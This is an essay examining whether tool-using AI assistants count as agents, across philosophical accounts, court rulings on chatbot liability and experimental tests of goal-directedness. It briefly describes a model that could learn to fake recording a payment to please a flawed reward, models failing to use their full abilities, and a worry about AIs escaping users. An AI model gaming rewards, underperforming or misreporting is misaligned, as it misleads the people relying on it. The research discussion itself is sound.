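Dung regards goal-directedness as the basic condition, and a system without any isn't an agent at all. The dimensions don't add up to a total score. If a_i and b_i are the levels of systems A and B on dimension i, A has more agency than B overall only if

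$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i \quad\text{and}\quad a_j > b_j \text{ for at least one } j$$

Under this rule, a thermostat may even rank as more of an agent than a conventional assistant. A thermostat keeps returning a room to a set temperature without a new request each time. A conventional assistant is more like a pocket calculator, which Dung says has no goals because there is no state that it keeps seeking. Neither a thermostat nor a conventional assistant plans or reflects. One could object that the thermostat pursues its goal in too few kinds of situation to count, but understanding many ways of saying "Text Anna" doesn't in itself raise an assistant's score on any of the five dimensions.

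Dung concludes that a chatbot without tools lacks autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and lacks efficacy because a person has to act on its text. Tools give a model-driven assistant some efficacy. If it also monitored the calendar and warned Priya about a delay without being asked, it would gain some autonomy. Reinforcement learning can provide the lower level of planning, because it rewards actions that are useful later. It is still an open question whether any assistant can reflect on its reasons in the way Dung requires.

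The efficacy dimension is the hardest to accept. It implies that an assistant has less agency when a setting makes it ask for permission, although a clerk whose letters need a countersignature is no less an agent. It also implies that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency. Dung accepts this but points out that they score high on every other dimension. This reply is reasonable as long as people use the whole profile rather than reducing it to "more" or "less" of an agent.

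### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, requires much less of an agent. As Barandiaran and Almendros summarise his account, an agent needs only the ability to perform certain actions and the autonomy to do so without outside control. According to Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an abstract for one of his talks, AI can act effectively and solve problems without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Floridi calls this a "decoupling" of successful agency from intelligence.

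A thermostat meets these conditions to a small degree, a conventional assistant meets them for the requests on its list, and a model-driven assistant meets them more fully. A model-driven assistant would fail to meet them only if someone had to direct it at every step.

Barandiaran and Almendros object that this makes almost any output an action. If the wind pushes someone towards a bicycle, that person hasn't reached for it. Barandiaran reverses Floridi's phrase and describes AI as intelligence without agency. He and Almendros call this intelligence collective because the models draw on what huge numbers of people have written. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, doesn't accept Floridi's claim that language models lack intelligence, and she also questions whether they are agents. She prefers a narrower sense of "agent", in which things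 can be "up to" the system.

Floridi could answer that he is asking how law and design should deal with these systems, and that a wrong payment costs the same whether or not anything intended it. That is a good reason to regulate assistants, but the damage alone doesn't show that "agent" is the right word for them, since a burst pipe also causes damage without any intention. Floridi and his critics agree that language models lack intentions of their own, and much of their dispute is about which of the models' remaining abilities should be called agency or intelligence.

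The table applies each account to the four systems, taking the assistant that handled the late message as the model-driven example.

| What the account requires | Thermostat | Conventional assistant | Model-driven assistant | Person | What could change the model-driven verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belief and a desire that cause the action | No | No | Possibly | Yes | Whether stable internal states of the right kind cause its calls |
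| Knowledge of what it is doing and why | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Whether its stated aims guide its calls or come from reading the log |
| Plans that settle questions and constrain later choices | No | No | Partly, within one task | Yes | Whether its decisions hold across steps and tasks |
| Self-maintenance by its own norms | No | No | No | Yes | Whether it keeps itself going through what it does |
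| A profile on five dimensions | Very low | Very low, perhaps below the thermostat | Some efficacy and planning, little autonomy | High on most or all | Whether it starts tasks unasked and reflects on its reasons |
| Effective action without outside control | Yes, in a small way | Yes, within its list | Yes | Yes | Whether someone has to direct every step |

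## Does it matter that developers wrote the actions and set the goals?

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents partly because a model's goals come from outside it. People also object on similar grounds to calling any kind of assistant an agent, since developers wrote the functions it runs and its goals come from its code, its training or the person speaking to it. On this view, when an assistant texts Priya, the developers and the user are acting, and the assistant is only their instrument.

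### Borrowed purposes

Searle's version of the objection is about meaning. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, which philosophers call derived intentionality. A thirsty person's wish for milk seems to be about milk whether or not anyone interprets it, so philosophers say it has original intentionality. Searle holds that a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality. On his view, "Anna" in an assistant's record stands for a particular woman only because developers and users treat it as her name, and the purpose of telling her about a delay belongs to the user.

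Dennett replied in a 1987 essay, "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", with a story about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. This person must hibernate in a capsule until then, and builds a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Nobody can foresee four centuries of problems, so the robot has to make its own plans. By Searle's standard, its goals all derive from the sleeper's. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living bodies in much the same way, as survival machines for genes. If being a survival machine makes the robot's goals derived, Dennett argues, people's goals are derived too.

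Searle rejects the comparison because a designer has purposes to pass on and natural selection doesn't. This seems to help Dennett more than Searle, because if a process without purposes produced creatures that have them, a purpose doesn't need to come from someone who already had one. It is hard to see why a designer's purposes should prevent a machine from having purposes too. A new employee gets most of the day's goals from a manager and still acts on them.

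Dennett's reply removes a general obstacle, but it doesn't make any particular assistant an agent. The drinks machine in his essay is closer to a conventional assistant than the robot is. It accepts US quarters, and when it is moved to Panama, it accepts quarter-balboa coins because it can't distinguish them from quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the state that used to register a quarter now registers a quarter-balboa because the new owners use it for that. Similarly, a company could connect the "send a message" intent to a function that only saves drafts. The classifier would work as before, but its output would serve a different purpose.

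### Learning to interpret and learning to act

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning makes the difference. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, a system acts for a reason only if learning gave one of its internal states the power to cause behaviour, and did so because of what that state indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks the idea into three conditions:

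1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird tries pecking at them, likes the taste, and from then on that state makes it peck. Dretske would say that the bird now thinks there are red pellets in front of it, and that this thought governs what it does. A thermostat also has a state that tracks the temperature and causes its behaviour. But an engineer connected that state to the behaviour, so by Dretske's standard the thermostat doesn't act for a reason.

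A conventional assistant learns only part of the process that turns a request into an action. Training gives its classifier internal states that track requests to send a message, and teaches it to output "send a message" when it is in one of those states. A developer then connects that output to the function that sends the message. Even if every message went to the wrong person, the connection would stay the same until a developer changed it.

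Reinforcement learning can teach a model to act on what its internal states indicate. Suppose a model practises on thousands of tasks like the late message and earns a reward whenever the right person hears about the delay. It never earns the reward if it stops at a calendar entry without guests, so it learns to look further when it reads one. Its internal state for "no guests" then causes the next calendar search because of what that state indicates.

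A deployed assistant also has tools that its model never saw in training, such as a hiking app's new function for comparing trails. The model can't have learned a connection to that particular function. It may have learned a general habit of calling whichever tool's description fits the next step, and Dretske's conditions can apply to that habit.

Butlin thinks the three conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each training picture, software compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted the network. AlexNet developed internal patterns that correlate with pandas and cause the answer "panda", so it meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. An intent classifier poses the same problem, since its labelling would count as an action but the sending would not.

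Butlin solves this by requiring a particular kind of learning. In training like AlexNet's, the system receives the correct answer each time, and its own answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a score, and its output helps determine its next input, so it can learn to do something because of what that makes possible later. On Butlin's "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some outputs selectively, through a process that is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and works to increase reward over a whole episode.

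Q-learning, one of Butlin's examples, shows how a useful but unrewarded step gains value. After each action, the system computes an error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

As in the formula for NJFun, Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, and R is the immediate reward. Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The system then adds part of the error to Q(s, a).

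Take a simplified late message with two steps, reading the calendar and then texting the guest, where only the second earns a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9 and the system corrects half of each error, the estimates develop like this:

| | Reading the calendar | Texting the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| After one attempt | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two attempts | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After three attempts | 0.45 | 0.875 |

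Reading the calendar earns no reward itself. It gains value from the second attempt onwards because it leads to a situation where the system can earn the reward. Language models usually learn by other methods, many of which score a whole attempt and then make the steps in successful attempts more likely. They can still qualify, because Butlin also accepts a method that averages the total reward that followed each action.

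Applied to the systems in this debate, the instrumental view gives these results:

| System | How it learned to choose its outputs | Agent on Butlin's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | It didn't | No |
| Conventional assistant | From correct labels for example requests | No |
| AT&T's NJFun | From rewards for whole phone calls | Yes |
| Language model that only predicts the next word | From the actual next word in existing texts | No |
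| Language model that only copied example tool calls | From the correct call in each example | No |
| Language model with rewards for completing tasks with tools | From the results of its own sequences of calls | Yes |

NJFun qualifies as a minimal agent even though people wrote all its options, because it learned which questions led to successful calls. Butlin doesn't claim that such systems reflect on their motives or have a goal "in mind" as a person does.

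The two rows about tool calls have an awkward consequence. One company could train an assistant with rewards, and another could train a copy on records of everything the first did. Both might handle Priya's message identically, but only the first would be an agent. Butlin accepts this because, in his view, whether something is an agent depends on its history. A perfect replica of a human adult that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't be an agent at first either.

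According to Butlin, Dennett objected to Dretske that it isn't clear why learning, rather than evolution or design, has to make the connection. Butlin answers that plants and thermostats would then count as agents, and that an agent may need some independence from what its designers knew. But Butlin mostly grants Dretske the point in order to pursue a different one. The answer is weak against a carefully built planning program, which has far more in common with a person than with a thermostat. The argument from learning is therefore a good reason to call some reward-trained assistants minimal agents, but a weaker reason to deny that anything else is an agent.

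It also casts doubt on the idea that developers simply set a model's goals. They choose the reward, and the model learns whatever earns it. In VAmoS Energy, the simulated caller often declared its goal met after calls that had failed. If developers used that caller's verdict as a reward, a model might learn to sound as though it had recorded a payment rather than to record it, even though everyone at the company wanted correct bills.

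### A short list of actions

An assistant can choose only among the functions that someone made available to it. An example in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* suggests that even someone with no alternatives can act. A man is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and the door is locked. When he wakes, he is delighted with the company and stays. He couldn't leave if he tried, but Locke says that he stays voluntarily, which makes staying something he does.

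Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for actions they couldn't have avoided. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and will force him if Jones shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt holds Jones responsible because Black's plan played no part in what happened. Similarly, a harness could block every tool call except a text to Priya. If the model chose that text anyway, the block wouldn't explain why the text was sent.

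Both stories are about a person, whom everyone already counts as an agent. They show that a person can lack options and still be an agent, but not that a system with few options is an agent.

A system can choose its actions even when it can't add to the list of possible ones. In chess, White has exactly 20 legal first moves, and a grandmaster chooses among them. A program that always plays the first move on its list has the same moves available but doesn't choose, so what matters is how the move is selected. In a conventional assistant, once the classifier has picked an intent, there is nothing left to select, however long the list is. NJFun selected from two options, and a model with three tools selects at every step.

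A short list of actions limits how an agent can pursue a goal. If the only tool sends texts and Priya's number is out of date, the assistant can't try her email address, however capable its model is. Someone watching would also have less evidence that it was pursuing a goal at all. In the extreme case, where only one output is possible in each situation, the assistant has no choice.

List, the philosopher who defends the agency reading, goes further than most by asking what it would take for an AI system to have free will. List sets three conditions:

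- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List disagrees with Frankfurt about the second condition. Martin Luther supposedly told his accusers "Here I stand; I can do no other", and Dennett used the case to argue that a free choice doesn't need alternatives. List thinks Luther had an alternative. He could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

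List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description, so software may meet this condition even though the same program with the same inputs and random numbers always produces the same output. If we specify every number inside the computer, only one tool call can follow. But if we say only that the assistant has found a meeting with eleven guests, many exact states fit that description. Some lead to a message to everyone and others to a message to the organiser, so both remain possible at this level. One could object that the second description just leaves out information. List would say the same about people, whose brains might also be deterministic in every detail. In a survey that List cites, almost 60% of philosophers called themselves compatibilists, who hold that determinism doesn't rule out free will.

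A mental state causally controls an action only if the system wouldn't have acted without that state and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. Suppose an assistant texts Priya because it thinks she doesn't know about the delay. It should not text her if it reads that she already knows, and it should still text her if the user words the request slightly differently. A model whose choice of recipient depended on trivial changes in wording would fail the second condition.

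List doesn't want every program to count as having free will. A simple chess computer seems to choose the move it rates highest, but one can also describe it as a rule that assigns a next position to every position. The rule explains the computer's play just as well without mentioning choice, so List sees no reason to attribute free will to the computer. The same goes for a thermostat and a conventional assistant. A model-driven assistant could qualify, because List allows that a system may be so complex that explaining it without goals and choices is not feasible in practice.

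List can say that a good explanation in terms of choice is evidence of free will, though not necessarily what free will consists in. Otherwise, an assistant could apparently lose its free will just because engineers invented better tools for explaining a model's calculations. If the explanation is only evidence, the new tools would show that the assistant never had free will. But then the present lack of a simpler explanation is fairly weak evidence that an assistant has it.

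Sven Nyholm, whom List discusses, objects that these systems act only when people start and supervise them, so we should see their agency as part of a collaboration between people and machines. List compares a system that waits for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. The comparison works for the period between the wake word and the reply, when the assistant may take a dozen steps without help, even if it would have done nothing all day unprompted.

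### Obedience

Even an assistant with many options normally does what it is told. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine compares Siri, Alexa and Cortana with the heroine of *Ella Enchanted*, a fairy tale by Gail Carson Levine. A curse forces Ella to obey any direct order, though she can resist for a while if the order doesn't demand immediate action, and she fantasises about smashing her headmistress's best china. The curse paralyses Ella's will, but according to the essay, the assistants have no will to paralyse because they have no preferences about what they do.

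According to the essay, having a will depends on wanting to do, or not to do, what one has been told. Consciousness alone wouldn't be enough. Galen Strawson's imaginary "weather watchers", for example, have desires about the weather but can't act and have no desires about their own behaviour. Programming a machine to refuse commands at random would only create an illusion of will.

This argument allows that someone can act while obeying. A waiter who brings water because a customer asked for it is obeying, and is plainly acting. The request gives the waiter a reason, which the waiter weighs along with others. If the customer had ordered whisky instead, the waiter might also consider whether the customer had drunk too much. Ella's orders, by contrast, cause her behaviour without serving as her reasons, so the essay denies that she really "follows" them.

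A conventional assistant resembles the cursed Ella in one respect, because a recognised command triggers its handler. In a model-driven assistant, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier calls also affect the next step, and the request may lead to a message, a question or a refusal. The request therefore works more like the customer's order than like the curse. On an account such as Davidson's, however, it would count as a reason only if the assistant had a belief and a desire.

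The essay also claims that the meaning of a request has no causal effect on what an artificial assistant does, because the assistant doesn't understand commands as Ella does. This is hard to reconcile with how a capable language model responds. "Text Anna that I'm not late" and "Don't text Anna that I'm late" use almost the same words but call for different actions, while "Let Anna know I'm on time" shares few words with the first request but calls for the same message. A system that reliably gets such cases right must be responding to something that closely follows meaning, even if it lacks Ella's kind of understanding.

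Current models also refuse some requests because of their content, so these refusals aren't the random kind that the essay dismisses. But they are still poor evidence of a will, because developers can train a model to refuse, and even a conventional assistant with a list of forbidden words refuses some requests. To show that a model has a will, one would have to find a lasting preference that explains its refusals and also affects what it does in other situations.

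According to the essay, giving an AI a will would be "tragically bad design", because the machine would try to break free of its users. But by the essay's own definition, wanting to do what one was told also counts as having a will, and a system that wanted this would have no reason to rebel. This doesn't show that developers could reliably build such a system.

### The model, the product or the company

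If an assistant is an agent, it isn't obvious what the agent is. List holds that free will would belong to the AI system as a whole and not to the device it runs on, just as a person, not their brain, makes choices. In the late-message example, the language model chose the calls but couldn't have made them without the harness. By this reasoning, the best candidate is the running assistant, which includes both the model and the harness. But if a company replaces the language model in an update and keeps the assistant's name, voice and stored information, List's account doesn't settle whether users are still dealing with the same agent.

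The company may also be an agent. List points out that economists explain what firms do by saying that they pursue profit and choose between options, and he thinks that suitably organised companies meet the three conditions for free will. Companies consist largely of people, who are also agents, so one agent can be part of another. "Alexa ordered the repair" and "Amazon ordered the repair" could then both be true.

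Courts have had to decide who pays when a chatbot gives wrong information. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had used the airline's chatbot in November 2022, on the day his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it also linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

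Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

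Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Rivers could decide the case without knowing whether the chatbot used fixed answers or a language model, so the decision provides no evidence about whether chatbots are agents. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, but that doesn't mean the employees weren't acting.

Two German courts reached similar results in May 2026. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot told people that the two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor held. The higher regional court in Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

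The other case, LG München I (2026), concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One overview answered a search about a publisher with "Yes" and described dishonest practices, mixing in information about unrelated companies. German courts had usually held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone had pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to apply this rule and treated the overview as Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court issued an interim injunction. Tech Times (2026) reported that Google said it would appeal.

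Rivers considered it irrelevant that a chatbot had produced the information, but the Munich judges held Google directly liable because its AI had composed something new instead of passing on what others had written. They described the statements as made by the AI itself but still attributed them to Google, because only Google could influence the algorithms. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees this as a shift from treating the system as a neutral conduit to treating it as an author whose operator must answer for it. On this reasoning, a company can't escape liability by pointing out how much its system does by itself, since that is part of what makes the company liable.

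California has put a similar rule into law. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. The law's definition of AI describes such systems as varying in their "level of autonomy", so it leaves open that an assistant can act autonomously and only bars that as a defence. The word "used" isn't limited to companies, so the rule could also cover someone who lets an assistant send messages unchecked, if it texts something damaging to the wrong person.

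## Can a test tell an agent from a device?

The courts could decide who was liable for a chatbot's answers without deciding whether it was an agent. AI researchers have used formulas and experiments to try to settle whether a system is an agent. Most of their proposals build on Dennett's intentional stance and test how well attributing a goal to a system predicts or explains what it does.

The late message makes a good test case if it fails to send. Suppose the user says "Tell Priya I'll be late", and the messaging service returns an error when the assistant tries to text her. The assistant might try the text again, or it might find another channel, such as email. An observer could be wrong to see the retry as mechanical or the switch as purposeful.

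Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the right response depends on the error. If the service is briefly overloaded, repeating the call may work. If a field is empty, the assistant has to fill it in, and if it lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. After a temporary error, when repeating the call was the purposeful response, five of the six mid-sized open models they tested did so in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. It also matters whether the model or the harness repeated the call. Toolkits such as LangChain offer ready-made code for retrying failed calls, so the harness may try again before the model has chosen anything.

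### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device maps inputs to outputs, as in "if the call fails, repeat it". An agent chooses whatever best serves some goal, though it may sometimes choose badly. If x is the series of inputs and y the series of outputs, and both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

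$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

M_g is the probability of the outputs if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. M_d is the probability of the same outputs if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

For the failed text, suppose there is only one candidate of each kind. These probabilities are invented:

| Next step after the error | Device that repeats failed calls | Agent that wants Priya to know | Probability of an agent |
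|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the text | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Try another channel | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Anything else | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

One retry is weak evidence of a device, because an agent might reasonably try again once. If the service stays down, a second and third retry make less and less sense. Suppose the agent's probability of retrying falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and then 0.05, while the device's stays at 0.80. If agent and device were equally likely at the start, the probability that the assistant is an agent after three retries is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.512), or about 0.2%.

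The 93% for switching channels is less reliable, because it depends on which devices are on the list. A developer could easily write a handler that sends an email whenever a text fails. If we add this second device, give it half the weight, and assume it switches channels 90% of the time, M_d for switching rises from 0.05 to 0.475. The probability of an agent falls to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.475), or about 60%. So a single switch to email isn't enough to distinguish a model-driven assistant from a conventional one with a good fallback.

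A greater variety of failures can. One version of the method gives each explanation a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so longer explanations start out less likely. Suppose that a rule for one kind of failure takes 10 bits, that the goal of informing Priya takes 30, and that both predict the behaviour perfectly. With n kinds of failure, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}=\frac{2^{-30}}{2^{-10n}}=2^{10n-30}$$

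With one kind of failure, the device is about a million times as likely as the agent. With three, they are equally likely, and with five, the agent is about a million times as likely as the device. The lengths are invented, but they show why breaking the text service, then the email service, then the address book is more informative than breaking the text service five times.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was over 200 million times as likely as the agent explanation. When it went straight to one balloon, the agent explanation was over 900 times as likely. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned towards the green one. The method classified it as a device unless agents were allowed to change goals occasionally, in which case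 it classified it as an agent. A test of an assistant would need to allow for this too, since the user may say "actually, tell Dan instead".

Software can pass this test without a language model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a router that stores the possible sequences of tools as a map with a cost for each step. When a tool fails, the router sets the cost of every route through it to infinity and calculates the lowest-cost route that remains. It calls a language model only if no route is left. A short goal, "finish the task at the lowest cost", predicts what the router will do after any single failure on the map, so it would probably count as an agent by this method, even though developers wrote every line of it. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to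 describe.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water, and it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects.

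Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70$$

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and p falls to 0.25, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows about the ice will choose left in order to slip right.

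In a simplified notation, let π be the system's rule for choosing and M the way its actions affect the world. An experimenter sets M to one value and then another, and checks whether

$$P(\pi\mid do(M=m))\neq P(\pi\mid do(M=m'))$$

Here "do" means the experimenter changes M instead of waiting for it to change. The system must have a way to learn about the change. The difference must also disappear when the system's choices no longer affect anything, since otherwise the system isn't adapting for the sake of the results.

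A similar experiment can separate goals from means. Suppose Priya has lost her phone, so a delivered text no longer informs her. If the assistant stops trying to deliver texts, delivery was only a means of informing her. If it still does everything it can to deliver them, delivery was the goal.

Suppose a hand-written handler sends texts through a messaging service that closes for good. The handler keeps calling the service until users complain and a developer releases a version that sends emails instead. The developer adapted to the change, not the handler. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. The thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. So the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that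 created it is. By the same reasoning, the handler is an agent only if we include its developers.

This conclusion also applies to a handler with an email fallback. When the text fails, the handler follows the same rule as before, with a different input. If emails started to arrive a day late while the service still reported success, the handler would keep sending them until a developer intervened.

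The result is harder to determine for a model-driven assistant. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is usually not an agent once training stops, because it can no longer adapt, though the training process is one. This would make AT&T's NJFun an agent only while its policy was being trained, whereas on Butlin's view it remains one because of how it learned. But if someone tells a language model in plain words that emails now take a day, it will probably choose another channel. Kenton and colleagues mention that people can easily be told about such changes in the same way. A sceptic could reply that the model's learned numbers are its real rule and that the news is just another input. A similar argument could apply to a person who hears the news, though people also go on learning.

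A more informative test would alter the effects of the assistant's actions without announcing the change. For example, the email tool could keep reporting success while replies in the calendar showed that the recipients had heard too late. If the assistant noticed the pattern and switched to texts, it would have adapted without a developer's help or a notice of the change. Kenton and colleagues' examples are thought experiments, so the verdicts on both kinds of assistant are inferences from the definition.

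### Measuring goals against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. They calculate how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing would. For a single choice d in situation s, with utility U for reaching the goal, the predicted probabilities are

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}$$

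The number β describes how reliably the system pursues the goal. At zero it chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the best option more and more often. The score uses whichever β fits the behaviour best:

$$\text{MEG}=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

where n is the number of options. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". In the worked example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

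We can apply this to an outage. Suppose there are four channels, exactly one works on any given day, each works equally often, and a status page shows which one. The goal is for Priya to get the message:

| Assistant | Score (maximum 1.39) |
|---|---|
| Always sends a text | 0 |
| Picks the working channel 70% of the time and each of the others 10% | 0.45 |
| Always picks the working channel | 1.39 |

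The assistant that always texts is perfectly predictable, but knowing the goal doesn't help to predict it. However, the assistant in the last row could be a conventional program in which a developer wrote "read the status page and use whatever works". The measure shows how closely behaviour follows a goal, but not who arranged for it to do so.

On ordinary days, a conventional assistant would score very well too. Suppose it picks the right person out of 200 contacts for 95% of requests, with its mistakes spread evenly over the others. If the goal is for the requested person to get the message, it scores about 4.8 out of a possible 5.3. The two kinds of assistant differ most when something unexpected happens, so a test of ordinary requests would miss the difference.

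Researchers have to include the request in their definition of the goal. If they measured only whether Priya received messages, an assistant that wrote to Dan on Tuesday, as asked, would look aimless. They also have to define the goal in terms of effects on the world. If they could invent any goal they liked, they could say that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation has the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal much. They also note that a system that reliably defeats a goal can score as highly as one that reliably achieves it, since neither result looks like an accident. For example, an assistant that always picked the broken one of two channels would get the highest score.

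Their experiments used a small grid with a cliff, and the score fell towards zero as the researchers made the moves more random. They did not test language models, and they warn that the calculation may be impractical for large problems. The scores for assistants above are calculated from invented numbers.

### Not able, or not trying?

An assistant may fail to reach Priya because it doesn't pursue the goal or because it isn't capable enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They measure how well a model does each part of a task on its own, and from this they estimate how well it would do the whole task if it used all its abilities:

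$$GD=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full ability}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

R is the average result. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than random actions.

Suppose an assistant notices a failed text 95% of the time when that is its only task, and finds an email address 90% of the time. If it always manages to send the email, it should reach Priya in about 86% of outages. If it actually reaches her in 45%, and random tool calls would reach her in 5%, its score is (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.86 − 0.05), or about 0.5. A weaker assistant that could reach her in at most 45% of outages, and did reach her in 45%, would score 1.

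Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 on tasks with three to five toy blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them with an inaccurate ruler, which it could use any number of times. In another, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it had to build such towers while some of its actions went wrong and random Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

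Most models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured the blocks less often when measuring was a step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then carried on measuring each one once. Encouraging the models to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but a shortfall remained.

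One of the additional tests resembles the failed message. The model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell partway through, and could then give up or start again. The models that rebuilt more mostly scored higher on the main tasks, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. This suggests that persistence after a setback is part of a more general tendency.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Its developers may have trained it to keep answers short, and this aim would compete with measuring a block ten times. People also balance what they were asked to do against saving effort. These models are old by now, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

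*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on something much closer to the failed message. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks with simulated tools, some of which fail at a chosen point. A temporary failure goes away if the model tries again. After a permanent failure, the model has to find another route or, in the simplest quarter of the tasks, stop because no other route exists. The researchers ran everything twice, the second time with a prompt that prepared the model for failures.

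| Tasks completed | No failure | Temporary error | Permanent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prepared | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prepared | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% |

The prompt brought Claude's results for temporary errors almost back to normal. Claude evidently could recover but often didn't, and Everitt and colleagues measure this kind of gap between ability and use. Permanent errors remained hard even for prepared models, and Zhu and colleagues often saw models stuck in fruitless trial and error. We therefore can't assume that a model-driven assistant will find another channel when one fails. Unprepared models did worst when a tool returned a plausible but wrong result, and Claude completed only about 6% of those tasks. An assistant would face the same problem if a messaging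 service reported "sent" when nothing had gone out.

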